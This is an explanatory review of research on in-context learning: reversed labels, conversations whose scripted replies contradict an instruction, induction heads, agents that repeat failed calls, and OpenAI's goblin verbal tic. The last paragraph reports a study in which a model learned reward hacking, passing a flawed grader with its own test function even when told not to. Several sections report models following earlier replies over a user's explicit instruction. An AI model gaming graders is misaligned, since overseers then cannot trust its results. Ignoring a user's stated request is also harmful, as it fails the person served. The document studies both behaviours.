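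Min and colleagues also tried examples whose labels were always wrong, which fully reverses the labels when there are only two. GPT-J lost nearly ten points on classification but still did better than with no examples, so it mostly kept to the ordinary labels. However, some of the tasks had more than two labels, and in those the wrong labels didn't follow a consistent rule.

### Larger models reversed more of their answers

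In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested reversed labels on five families of models from OpenAI and Google. They used six tasks with two labels each, and put 16 examples of each label in the prompt. They reversed a growing share of the labels, from none to all. Reversing half of them is equivalent to assigning them at random.

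When every label was reversed, the accuracy of small models hardly changed. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means that it reversed about 84% of its judgements by the formula above. The GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. Google's PaLM models provide the clearest evidence on the effect of size, because the three versions were trained on the same data and differed only in their number of parameters. The lowest PaLM score was 31%.

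On Memo Trap, by contrast, larger models were usually worse at departing from a familiar saying. Larger models presumably have stronger priors about reviews too, but 32 consistent examples may provide more evidence against a prior than a single request does.

Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". This serves as a control, because the model must still learn the pairing from the examples but has no prior against it. Small models did much worse with these labels than with ordinary ones, so their failure to follow reversed labels came partly from a limited ability to learn pairings. Large models did almost as well as with ordinary labels. Models nearly always did better with unrelated labels than with reversed ones. The gap was especially large for medium-sized models, which is good evidence that the prior made reversed labels harder for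 them to follow. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than reversed ones.

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, made models less likely to follow reversed labels. The tuned versions of PaLM never scored below chance against the correct labels, even when all the labels in the examples were reversed. Yet they were better than the originals at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that the tuning strengthened the ability to learn new pairings, but strengthened the use of prior knowledge more.

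Different fine-tuning can undo this. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on examples with arbitrary labels, so that they can't rely on what the labels mean. Afterwards, models of every size were much better at following reversed labels, although none of the training examples had them. Fine-tuning on the reversed task itself also helps. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to say whether a series of steps led back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. They did badly with only examples in the prompt and much better after fine-tuning, especially when the prompt also included examples.

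*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same effect of size in other model families, but described the larger models as more easily affected by noise. Both descriptions fit the behaviour, since the examples don't show whether someone reversed the labels on purpose.

### Small models with up to eight examples

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested whether more recent small models can learn reversed labels. It used eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and eight tasks, including film reviews, hate speech and news topics. Each prompt contained one, two, four or eight examples.

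The headline result is that the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in every condition. But this would be true of any model, because the study defines the rate as

P(answer = true label and answer = reversed label)

The true label and the reversed label are always different, so no answer can match both. Even a model that reversed every label would have a rate of zero.

The study's other figures are more useful. On a task with two labels, every answer that doesn't match the ordinary label matches the reversed one. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reversed label for one set of film reviews. The last column gives this percentage when the examples were labelled correctly, which indicates how many matches to expect from ordinary mistakes.

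| Model | No examples | 1 reversed | 4 reversed | 8 reversed | 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 9.5 | 21.5 | 33.6 | 62.6 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 9.6 | 13.4 | 31.4 | 52.6 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.2 | 7.7 | 35.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.2 | 23.9 | 32.0 | 44.2 | 9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.8 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 39.1 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.4 | 9.9 | 27.0 | 37.0 | 6.9 |
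| Gemma 3 1B | 51.1 | 16.0 | 26.5 | 33.1 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.9 | 13.0 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 9.3 |

On average, the models gave the reversed label 42% of the time after eight reversed examples, compared with 9% after eight correct ones. For every model, the effect was still growing when the test stopped at eight. The results show that eight examples are usually not enough to make small models flip their labels, but the paper's conclusion that they cannot do so is too strong.

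Each prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review as "POS" or "NEG", worded the same way whether the examples were correct or reversed. A model that kept to the ordinary labels was therefore following the instruction. Krishna Kumar did not try a prompt that stated the reversal in words, so the study can't separate the effect of the prior from that of the instruction.

The evidence of failure is better for tasks with more than two labels. For news topics, Krishna Kumar shifted each label to the next in a cycle, so that world news became "sports", sport became "business", and so on. After eight of these examples, only about two per label, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 gave the ordinary label 43.9% of the time and the shifted one 20.8%. The other two labels made up the remaining 35%, or about 18% each. The examples disrupted the model's usual answers without teaching it much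 about the new rule.

### Seven small models that all learned

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) suggests that even smaller models do better. The study tested seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three were transformers, two were state-space models, and two combined both designs. State-space models carry forward a compressed summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. All seven models learned reversed labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech and judging sentiment. The models that could look back at earlier tokens gained most from additional examples.

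The two studies define success differently, so their findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues counted a model as having learned the reversal if it matched the new labels more often with examples than without. A model that went from 10% to 40% would qualify, even though it still gave the ordinary label most of the time. By that standard, seven of the eight models in the table above also learned the reversal. The exception is the smallest Gemma, which was close to guessing without examples.

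Wang and colleagues also used up to 32 examples instead of eight. They counted the listed option that the model scored highest as its answer, whereas Krishna Kumar let the models write an answer and discarded any that didn't match a label. Either difference could have affected the results, and neither study varied these choices separately.

Incorrect labels also affected Wang and colleagues' models more than they had affected Min and colleagues' models. When at most a quarter of the labels were right, adding more examples lowered accuracy. The researchers note that this contradicts the 2022 finding. Newer small models may be better at learning from their prompts than older ones of similar size.

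### When the labels override the meaning

Examples can also have too much influence. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks", each followed by the label "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models correctly labelled a new description of a dog at most 12% of the time. With a balanced mix of labels, they scored between 51% and 86%. Liu found similar failures for sentiment, temperature and size.

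Nonsense labels had a similar effect. When the examples were labeled with a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models assigned 42% to 67% of their probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to "dog".

Liu's results can be reconciled with the experiments with reversed labels, in which models often kept to the ordinary meaning, because examples can separately affect which labels a model chooses from and which of those labels it pairs with a given text. The results suggest that small models very quickly adopt the set of labels in the examples. A reversed prompt contains both "positive" and "negative", so the set doesn't determine which label goes with a text, and the model's prior about the pairing still matters. This also fits Min and colleagues' finding that the choice of label words mattered more than whether the labels were correct.

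It is less clear that the models were making a mistake, since the prompt didn't tell them to identify the animal. Someone who sees eight items in a row labelled "cat" might reasonably conclude that everything on the list gets that label. Two instruction-tuned models behaved the same way on plain prompts, but for one of them, putting the prompt in chat format reduced the gap between balanced and one-label examples to 18 points.

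The order of the examples greatly affected accuracy, which rose from 0% to 100% when the last of the eight examples had the correct label but did not change when the same example came first.

### An equation for the switch

If each reversed example adds some evidence against the ordinary labels, it should be possible to predict how many examples a model needs before it switches. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose an equation for this. They treat a language model as dividing its belief between two behaviours, here reversed and ordinary labelling. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

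odds after the examples = prior odds × (probability of the examples if labels are reversed / probability of the examples if labels are ordinary)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If every example counted equally, the logarithm of the last term would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. Earlier studies found that later examples add less than earlier ones, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example contributes A/n^α, where A is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions of N examples gives approximately

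A × N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

Writing γ for A/(1 − α), the log odds in favour of reversed labels are

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

and the probability of a reversed answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds))

Here b is the prior log odds, which is negative if the model starts out favouring ordinary labels. A larger γ means that the examples carry more weight. The model switches when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

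N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

As an invented example, suppose that b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. This value of b means that the model initially favours ordinary labels by about 400 to 1. Then N* = (6/1.5)² = 16, so the model should switch to the reversed labels after 16 examples.

| Reversed examples | Log odds | Probability of a reversed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −3.0 | 5% |
| 8 | −1.8 | 15% |
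| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 32 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 64 | 6.0 | 99.8% |

A researcher who tested this model with only eight examples would conclude that it can't learn reversed labels, but one who used 32 would conclude that it can. Krishna Kumar's experiments used at most eight examples and those by Jerry Wei and colleagues used up to 32, which may be one reason they reached such different conclusions.

The formula also shows how a larger model could switch sooner despite a stronger prior. If b changed to −9 and γ to 4.5, the model would initially favour ordinary labels by about 8,000 to 1 but would switch after four examples, since (9/4.5)² = 4. If b changed to −12 and γ stayed at 1.5, it would need 64 examples.

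The researchers' derivation covers mixed labels as well. If R of the examples have reversed labels and O have ordinary ones, then

log odds = b + γN^(−α)(R − O)

With random labels, R and O are about equal, so the last term is close to zero and the prior determines the answer. Min and colleagues observed roughly this.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" shifted in a cycle. They also pushed the model towards or away from the new labels by adding numbers to its internal activity, a technique called activation steering. In the equation, steering adds a constant to b. The correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities was 0.96. The model needed many more examples than on the researchers' other tasks.

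The fit is impressive for an equation with four adjustable numbers (b, γ, α and the strength of the steering effect), but it is a limited test of the switch point. The researchers tested the equation on steering strengths they had left out of the fitting, but they did not leave out any numbers of examples. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the equation can predict what a model will do with a longer prompt than any used in the fitting. They also averaged over 100 sets of examples for each prompt length, which hides variation between individual prompts.

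Two other findings don't fit the equation well. The equation implies that a model will always switch if it receives enough consistent examples, but *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* reports that performance on reversed labels stopped improving as examples accumulated. The equation also counts examples regardless of their order, so it can't explain why a correct label had so much more effect in last place than in first in Liu's experiments.

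Liu makes a broader argument against Bayesian accounts. In the middle layers of a small Llama model, a simple readout of the internal activity gave the right animal almost every time, even when all the examples had the wrong label. By the final layers, the wrong label had replaced it. Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would work out the right answer and discard it. But identifying the animal could be one step in the calculation. A model could recognise a dog and still conclude from the examples that the next label will be "cat".

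## Conversations that contradict the instruction

In most experiments with reversed labels, only the examples indicate what the model should do. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests examples that contradict an explicit instruction. A user asks for one kind of answer, but up to 50 replies in the conversation, scripted by the researchers and presented to the model as its own, give another kind. The model then answers a new question freely.

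The pattern of answering every question with "EU" comes from the prompt, not from training. Training supplied only a general tendency to continue patterns, which also lets a model learn a task from examples.

### Up to 50 contrary replies

In the simplest version, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA", then asks a factual question. The scripted reply is "EU". The user asks an unrelated question without commenting on the reply, and the next scripted reply is also "EU". After a set number of these replies, the model generates its own answer. "USA" counts as following the instruction and "EU" as following the pattern.

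Five of the instructions, including this one, asked for a fixed output. The other four used two pairs of sentences: "I love being helpful" and "I hate being helpful", and "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat". Each sentence served once as the instruction and once as the pattern. Eight more instructions asked for answers that varied with the question, such as translating each question into Russian when the scripted replies were in French, or writing code in JavaScript when the scripted replies were in Python.

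Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models at twelve conversation lengths, from 1 to 50 scripted replies. They used 35 sets of questions at each length, for a total of 420 trials per model and instruction. The table shows the average instruction-following rate in per cent, and the number of scripted replies at which the rate first fell to 50% or lower.

| Model | Fixed outputs | Falls to 50% at | Varied outputs | Falls to 50% at |
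|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | never | 70 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 50 | 57 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 16 | 67 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 8 | 62 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 2 | 54 | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 10 | 1 | 57 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 2 | 42 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
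| Hermes 4 70B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 1 | 32 | 6 |
| Average | 27 | | 43 | |

Another table in the paper gives GPT-5.2's rate for fixed outputs as 17% instead of 10%, without explaining the difference.

The averages depend on the choice of lengths. Half of the twelve conversations had eight scripted replies or fewer, so a model that always obeyed up to that point and never afterwards would score 50%. Most models stopped obeying much sooner on fixed outputs, and four followed the instruction at most 50% of the time after a single contrary reply. Llama 3.3 still followed it 95% of the time after 50 replies. Camassa and Shiller mention Meta's training methods and the format of the chat as possible reasons but do not reach a conclusion.

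All of these models can write "USA", so inability probably does not explain the low scores. But even the shortest conversation contained one contrary reply. Without a condition that had none, it is impossible to tell how much the contrary replies lowered the scores.

For fixed outputs, the rates did not correlate significantly with scores on two standard tests, one of scientific knowledge and one of instruction following. But with only 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. For varied outputs, the correlation with the instruction-following test was 0.55, just short of significance. The researchers tested more than one size of model in two families, Gemma and Qwen3, and in both the smaller model did better on fixed outputs.

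Training methods made some difference. Camassa and Shiller compared versions of OLMo 3.1 from successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's rate was 4% on both fixed and varied outputs. After direct preference optimisation, it was 11% on fixed outputs and 22% on varied ones. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not increase either rate.

### Instructions that agree with trained values

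Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to output a fixed sentence 87% of the time when the sentence agreed with its trained values or with the facts, such as "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round". It followed them 6% of the time when the sentence had the opposite meaning.

The scripted replies always contradicted the instruction, so these two cases differ in which side training was on. When the instruction was "The earth is round", it had the model's prior behind it, and only the replies opposed it. When the instruction was "The earth is flat", both the prior and the replies opposed it. The remaining pair, "USA" and "EU", is closer to neutral. Opus averaged 49.2% over the five fixed-output instructions, so its rate for the neutral one must have been about

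5 × 49.2 − 2 × 87 − 2 × 6 = 60%

Compared with this, agreement with training raised the rate by 27 points and disagreement lowered it by 54.

Some of that drop may be unrelated to the conversation. Opus might be reluctant to answer a question about chemistry with "The earth is flat" even if no earlier reply contradicted it, and the experiment had no condition to test for this. The gap also shrank to one point when Opus had to express a liking or dislike of being helpful in longer answers.

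Other models varied widely. The average gap was 12 points for fixed outputs and 4 for varied ones, compared with 22 and 48 for GPT-5.2. Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express a *dislike* of helpfulness more often, by 51 points. The results are good evidence that a model's training can affect which instructions it keeps following when the conversation contradicts them, but they don't support a general rule that models follow agreeable instructions for longer.

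### Reasoning helped, with exceptions

Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% or 17%, depending on the table, to 64% on fixed outputs, and from 57% to 92% on varied outputs. Hermes 4's rate rose from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on varied outputs.

Three examples of Hermes 4's reasoning show different ways it failed to follow the instruction. In one, the instruction was to translate into Russian, but 43 earlier replies had been in French. The model wavered, then concluded that the user had probably meant French. In another, it was told to write "I hate being helpful" and reasoned that the assistant must be programmed to avoid negative statements. In the third, it noted that the earlier replies of "EU" were mistakes and resolved to answer "USA" from then on, but still wrote "EU".

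Only the third example is a clear override. The model stated the instruction, identified the conflict and chose the right answer, so neither a misunderstanding nor a different view of the user's wishes can explain the output. These are selected examples, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is.

The models also had a limited ability to predict what they would do. When asked just before the last question whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern, they were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting the pattern would have been right about 73% of the time. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but did so 93% of the time. Making a prediction could also change the answer, raising GPT-5.2's rate from 10% to 33% and lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 41% to 14%.

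### Has the user changed the request?

Hermes 4's reasoning about French suggests an objection to the whole experiment. A user who asks for Russian, receives French 43 times and never complains may be happy with French, so a model that continues in French may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the user's silence. Goworek and Dubossarsky raised a similar possibility about sentences that seem to reverse a redefinition.

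The objection is stronger for long conversations than for short ones. Four models followed the instruction at most half the time after one contrary reply, and a user who lets one mistake pass has hardly withdrawn the request. A user also seems more likely to settle for French than to want "EU" as the answer to who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.

Camassa and Shiller tested the idea more directly by telling six models about the script. The user's message now explained that the assistant's replies would be hardcoded to follow the pattern, that this would stop at some point, and that the model should take care to give the requested answer. A model told this has no reason to treat the replies as a sign of what the user wants. The table shows instruction-following rates in per cent for "USA" and "EU".

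| Model | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 52 |
| Average | 40 | 48 |

Five of the six models improved, which gives the objection some support. But even after the message ruled out the charitable interpretation, the larger Gemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed most of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed more than half the time. Reinterpreting the request can therefore explain only part of the effect. Even the improvement may have another cause, because the explanation also repeated the instruction.

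The drop for Llama 3.3 is puzzling. Camassa and Shiller attribute it to noise, since they ran only 15 trials at each length, but this is implausible because a model that obeys 99% of the time would almost never fail in half of 15 trials. The explanation given to the models mentioned the pattern word and didn't say when the script would end, so Llama may have treated the last question as part of the script. GPT-5.2's 73% without the explanation is also far above its rate in the main experiment, perhaps because its reasoning was on. The models sampled their answers here instead of always giving the most probable one, but this had little effect on the other models.

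### Induction heads

If a model can continue a pattern that it has just identified as a mistake, part of the cause may be a process that doesn't depend on what the text means. The leading candidate is copying by *induction heads*. An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects earlier tokens and passes information from them to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated sequence:

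1. One head adds to each token a record of the token before it.
2. The induction head uses these records to find an earlier place where the current token, A, was followed by another token, B.
3. It raises the score of B, which makes the model more likely to write B next.

The process works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. In the fixed-output conversations, every assistant reply opens with the same marker, followed by "EU". When the model reaches the marker again, an induction head would raise the score of "EU", whether or not the earlier replies were right.

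If copying is responsible, varied replies should have less effect, because they give the heads no single string to copy. All the models except the two Llamas, 11 of 13, followed instructions more often with varied replies. But the tasks with varied replies also required the model to use the content of each question, which could have helped for other reasons. So Camassa and Shiller added two kinds of task. In one, the model had to label each question "science" or "humanities" while the scripted replies said "economics", so it had to read the question but write only one word. In the other, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals while the replies were about geography, or the reverse. The table shows the instruction-following rates in per cent.

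| Task | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "USA" | 8 | 10 | 99 |
| Label the question | 20 | 17 | 93 |
| Write about geography | 42 | 79 | 51 |
| Write about animals | 40 | 94 | 73 |
| Original varied tasks | 38 | 57 | 70 |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, variety in the output mattered much more than reading the question. Camassa and Shiller conclude that output diversity is the main source of resistance. However, Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, which copying alone can't explain. The varied replies were also longer and more like ordinary answers, so variety may not be the only thing that helped.

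These results concern outputs only. The evidence that induction heads drive learning from context comes from other models. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only transformers, where disabling the heads greatly reduced learning from context. For large models, they rate the evidence that the heads account for most of this learning as medium and correlational.

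Later experiments support a narrower role for induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that disabling the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying in three small open models but had weak or non-significant effects in the GPT-2 family. Disabling another component in the same layer had at least as large an effect. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) cites work by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a small share of induction heads cut the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

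In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue that such losses come mainly from heads that have a second function. These *function-vector heads* encode the task that the examples demonstrate, and adding their output to another prompt can make a model perform the task without examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the main function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. These results weaken the case that copying explains learning from examples in general. But the tests required new answers to new questions, whereas a model that writes "EU" for the fifth time is repeating a string, which is what induction heads do.

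The closest causal evidence comes from prompts with wrong labels. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found that correct and incorrect examples led to similar answers in a model's early layers and different ones in its later layers. GPT-J was right 37% of the time after examples with wrong labels, but 48% when the researchers disabled its later layers. They also identified late attention heads that copied wrong labels from similar examples. Removing five of these heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples, and had almost no effect when the examples were correct. Copying heads therefore contributed to the errors, but most of the gap remains unexplained, and the models tested are now several years old. A similar test on an open model such as Gemma 3, with an instruction to write "USA" and repeated replies of "EU", would show whether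 heads of this kind cause the model to follow its earlier replies instead of the instruction.

### Agents that repeat a failed call

A user's silence can suggest approval, but an error message can't. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied small agents, language models that carry out tasks by sending commands, or *calls*, to other programs. When a call fails, the surrounding software usually adds both the call and the error message to the conversation and asks the model to continue. The error message is a correction, and the model should become less likely to write the same call again. Gumaan measured this as

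G = log p(failed call, before the attempt) − log p(failed call, after the error message)

A positive G means the correction worked. G was negative for all six models tested (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), averaging −17.4. Each token in the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable. Among four candidate calls, the failed one rose in probability from 6% to 54%. The correct call also became more probable, but by much less.

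To test whether the models had misunderstood the error messages, Gumaan replaced them with a neutral acknowledgement that the program had recorded the call. About 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the presence of the call in the conversation. The error messages made repetition slightly more likely for office tasks and slightly less likely for program repair. A second failure of the same call made another repeat even more likely. Repetition also strengthens the pattern in Bigelow and colleagues' belief-updating equation, but here every instance came with evidence against it.

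Gumaan then tested one 0.5-billion-parameter model on 24 tasks and compared ways to stop the repetition. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, the percentage of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure, and the percentage of attempts that ended in a loop.

| Treatment of a failed call | Tasks solved | Repeated failures | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 42 | 31 | 29 |
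| Also tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Replace the call with a description of the error | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| Delete the call and the error message | 33 | 80 | 67 |
| Keep both, and block the failed call | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| Use the description, and block the failed call | 33 | 7 | 4 |

The instruction not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on repetition. It changed almost nothing in the probability test, and the fall from 31% to 24% in the task test could be chance. There were so few tasks that the instruction might still reduce repetition by a useful amount. Gumaan later writes that the instruction increased exact repetition, which contradicts the table. The instruction did raise the number of tasks solved, but Gumaan leaves the reason open.

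The software enforced the ban by setting the probability of a failed call's last token to zero whenever the model had written the rest of that call. This reduced repetition more than any other single change but didn't help the model solve more tasks. In one case, the model kept adding pieces of the error message to the same faulty call, which avoided exact repeats but never fixed the mistake.

Deletion had the worst result because the model always chose the most probable output. Removing every trace of the failure restored the prompt that had produced it, so the model wrote the same call again. Clearing a conversation can help in other settings. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) let models sample their answers, so the same prompt could lead to different actions. Whenever the history reached twelve exchanges, they cut it back to the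 latest one. Compared with keeping the full history, this raised the average score over eight tasks from 54 to 69 for Qwen3-8B and from 65 to 71 for GPT-4o-mini.

Wan and colleagues also found that models paid particular attention to the matching position in their earlier replies, which is consistent with copying but doesn't prove that copying caused the lower scores. Their models were larger than Gumaan's, so an agent's own history can also be a problem above 1.7 billion parameters. We don't know whether an error message still makes a repeat more likely in models of that size. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family that Gumaan tested, but the trend is too uncertain to predict the effect in larger models.

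## The goblin habit in OpenAI's models

In April 2026, people reading the published code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found an unusual line in its system prompt, the text that software places before a user's message. The line told the newly released GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, gremlins, trolls, pigeons or any other animal or creature that wasn't clearly relevant to the request. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* (2026) noted that the line appears twice.

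The goblin habit came from training, unlike the repeated "EU" in the scripted conversations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage something else.

### How OpenAI found the source

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how often the words appeared before the launch, so these figures don't show how common they were. The company did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

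The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists "because ovens are filthy little goblins" among the phrases that users reported. This time OpenAI found that the creatures were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The system prompt for Nerdy described a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and instructed the model to use playful language, but the published parts of the prompt don't mention goblins.

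Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other personalities produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so the ratio between their rates per response was

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Some of this difference may come from the users. People who choose a nerdy personality probably talk about fantasy games more than average. OpenAI's next comparison avoided that problem by looking at different answers to the same task.

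### A reward for playful answers

OpenAI had trained its models to adopt the personalities through reinforcement learning. It used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with either word.

OpenAI doesn't report how much higher. Nor does the comparison show that the scoring system favoured the word itself, since an answer with a goblin in it may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the answer again would separate the two. But the model could learn the word either way. In a typical reinforcement learning method, the update to the weights is proportional to

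(reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(answer)

The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make the answer more probable. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a high score makes every token more probable, including "goblin", regardless of why the answer scored well.

### Why the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

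This could happen because the same weights produce the model's answers with or without the Nerdy prompt. In an invented example, training adds 2.3 to the score of "goblin" in both cases. Under the formula for token probabilities, this multiplies the word's odds by exp(2.3), or about 10. If the word's probability at some point in an answer was 0.5% with the prompt and 0.01% without it, it becomes about 5% and 0.1%. Applying a reward only under one prompt does not by itself prevent the word from becoming more likely elsewhere.

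The increases look less even in the released models. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* (2026) gives the figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and they fell under Efficient and Professional. OpenAI doesn't explain why these changes vary so much when the increases during training were nearly equal. The two models may differ in many other ways, and the training may also have strengthened the link between the Nerdy prompt and goblins in particular.

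OpenAI also describes a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of those answers contain "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on them makes the word more probable still.

Answers reused as training data can be separated from the prompts that produced them. If a goblin answer becomes an example for an ordinary request, fine-tuning teaches the model to use the word in that setting. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other verbal tics. Most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. OpenAI did not measure how much of the spread came from reusing answers and how much came directly from the reward.

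### Teaching other models to mention goblins

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to reproduce the spread in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had a model answer ordinary requests as a nerdy mentor who always mentions goblins, then fine-tuned copies of the two models on those answers. Each copy saw a different system prompt in training. They measured how confined the habit was as

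narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under the other prompts. Llama's rates were 60% and 51%. But when the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate 62 percentage points higher than under the others.

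On this evidence, a Nerdy habit should not have spread much. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt, and that the effects of training spread widely when the training prompt brings out a persona close to that default. They used the models' internal activity before fine-tuning to measure the distance between personas. Across four behaviours and 15 prompts, the effects of training were narrower when the distance was greater, with average correlations between distance and narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

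The order of training may explain the difference from OpenAI's case. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit without a system prompt, then continued training under one of three special prompts. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins, in per cent, averaged over the three prompts.

| Training | Under the special prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
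| Without a system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| With the special prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Without a system prompt, then with the special prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Once the model had the habit in ordinary conversation, more training under a special prompt strengthened it everywhere. OpenAI's loop would produce a similar result if goblin answers entered the general fine-tuning data and later training rewarded them again under Nerdy. However, the experiment used far smaller models and relied on fine-tuning throughout, while the spread in OpenAI's models began with reinforcement learning.

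Zhao and colleagues tested reinforcement learning separately, with a different habit. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and that function raised no error. Models learned to exploit this flaw instead of solving the problem, a behaviour known as *reward hacking*. They did so in 49.8% of answers under the programmer prompt used in training, 41.8% without a system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt with an instruction not to resort to reward hacking.

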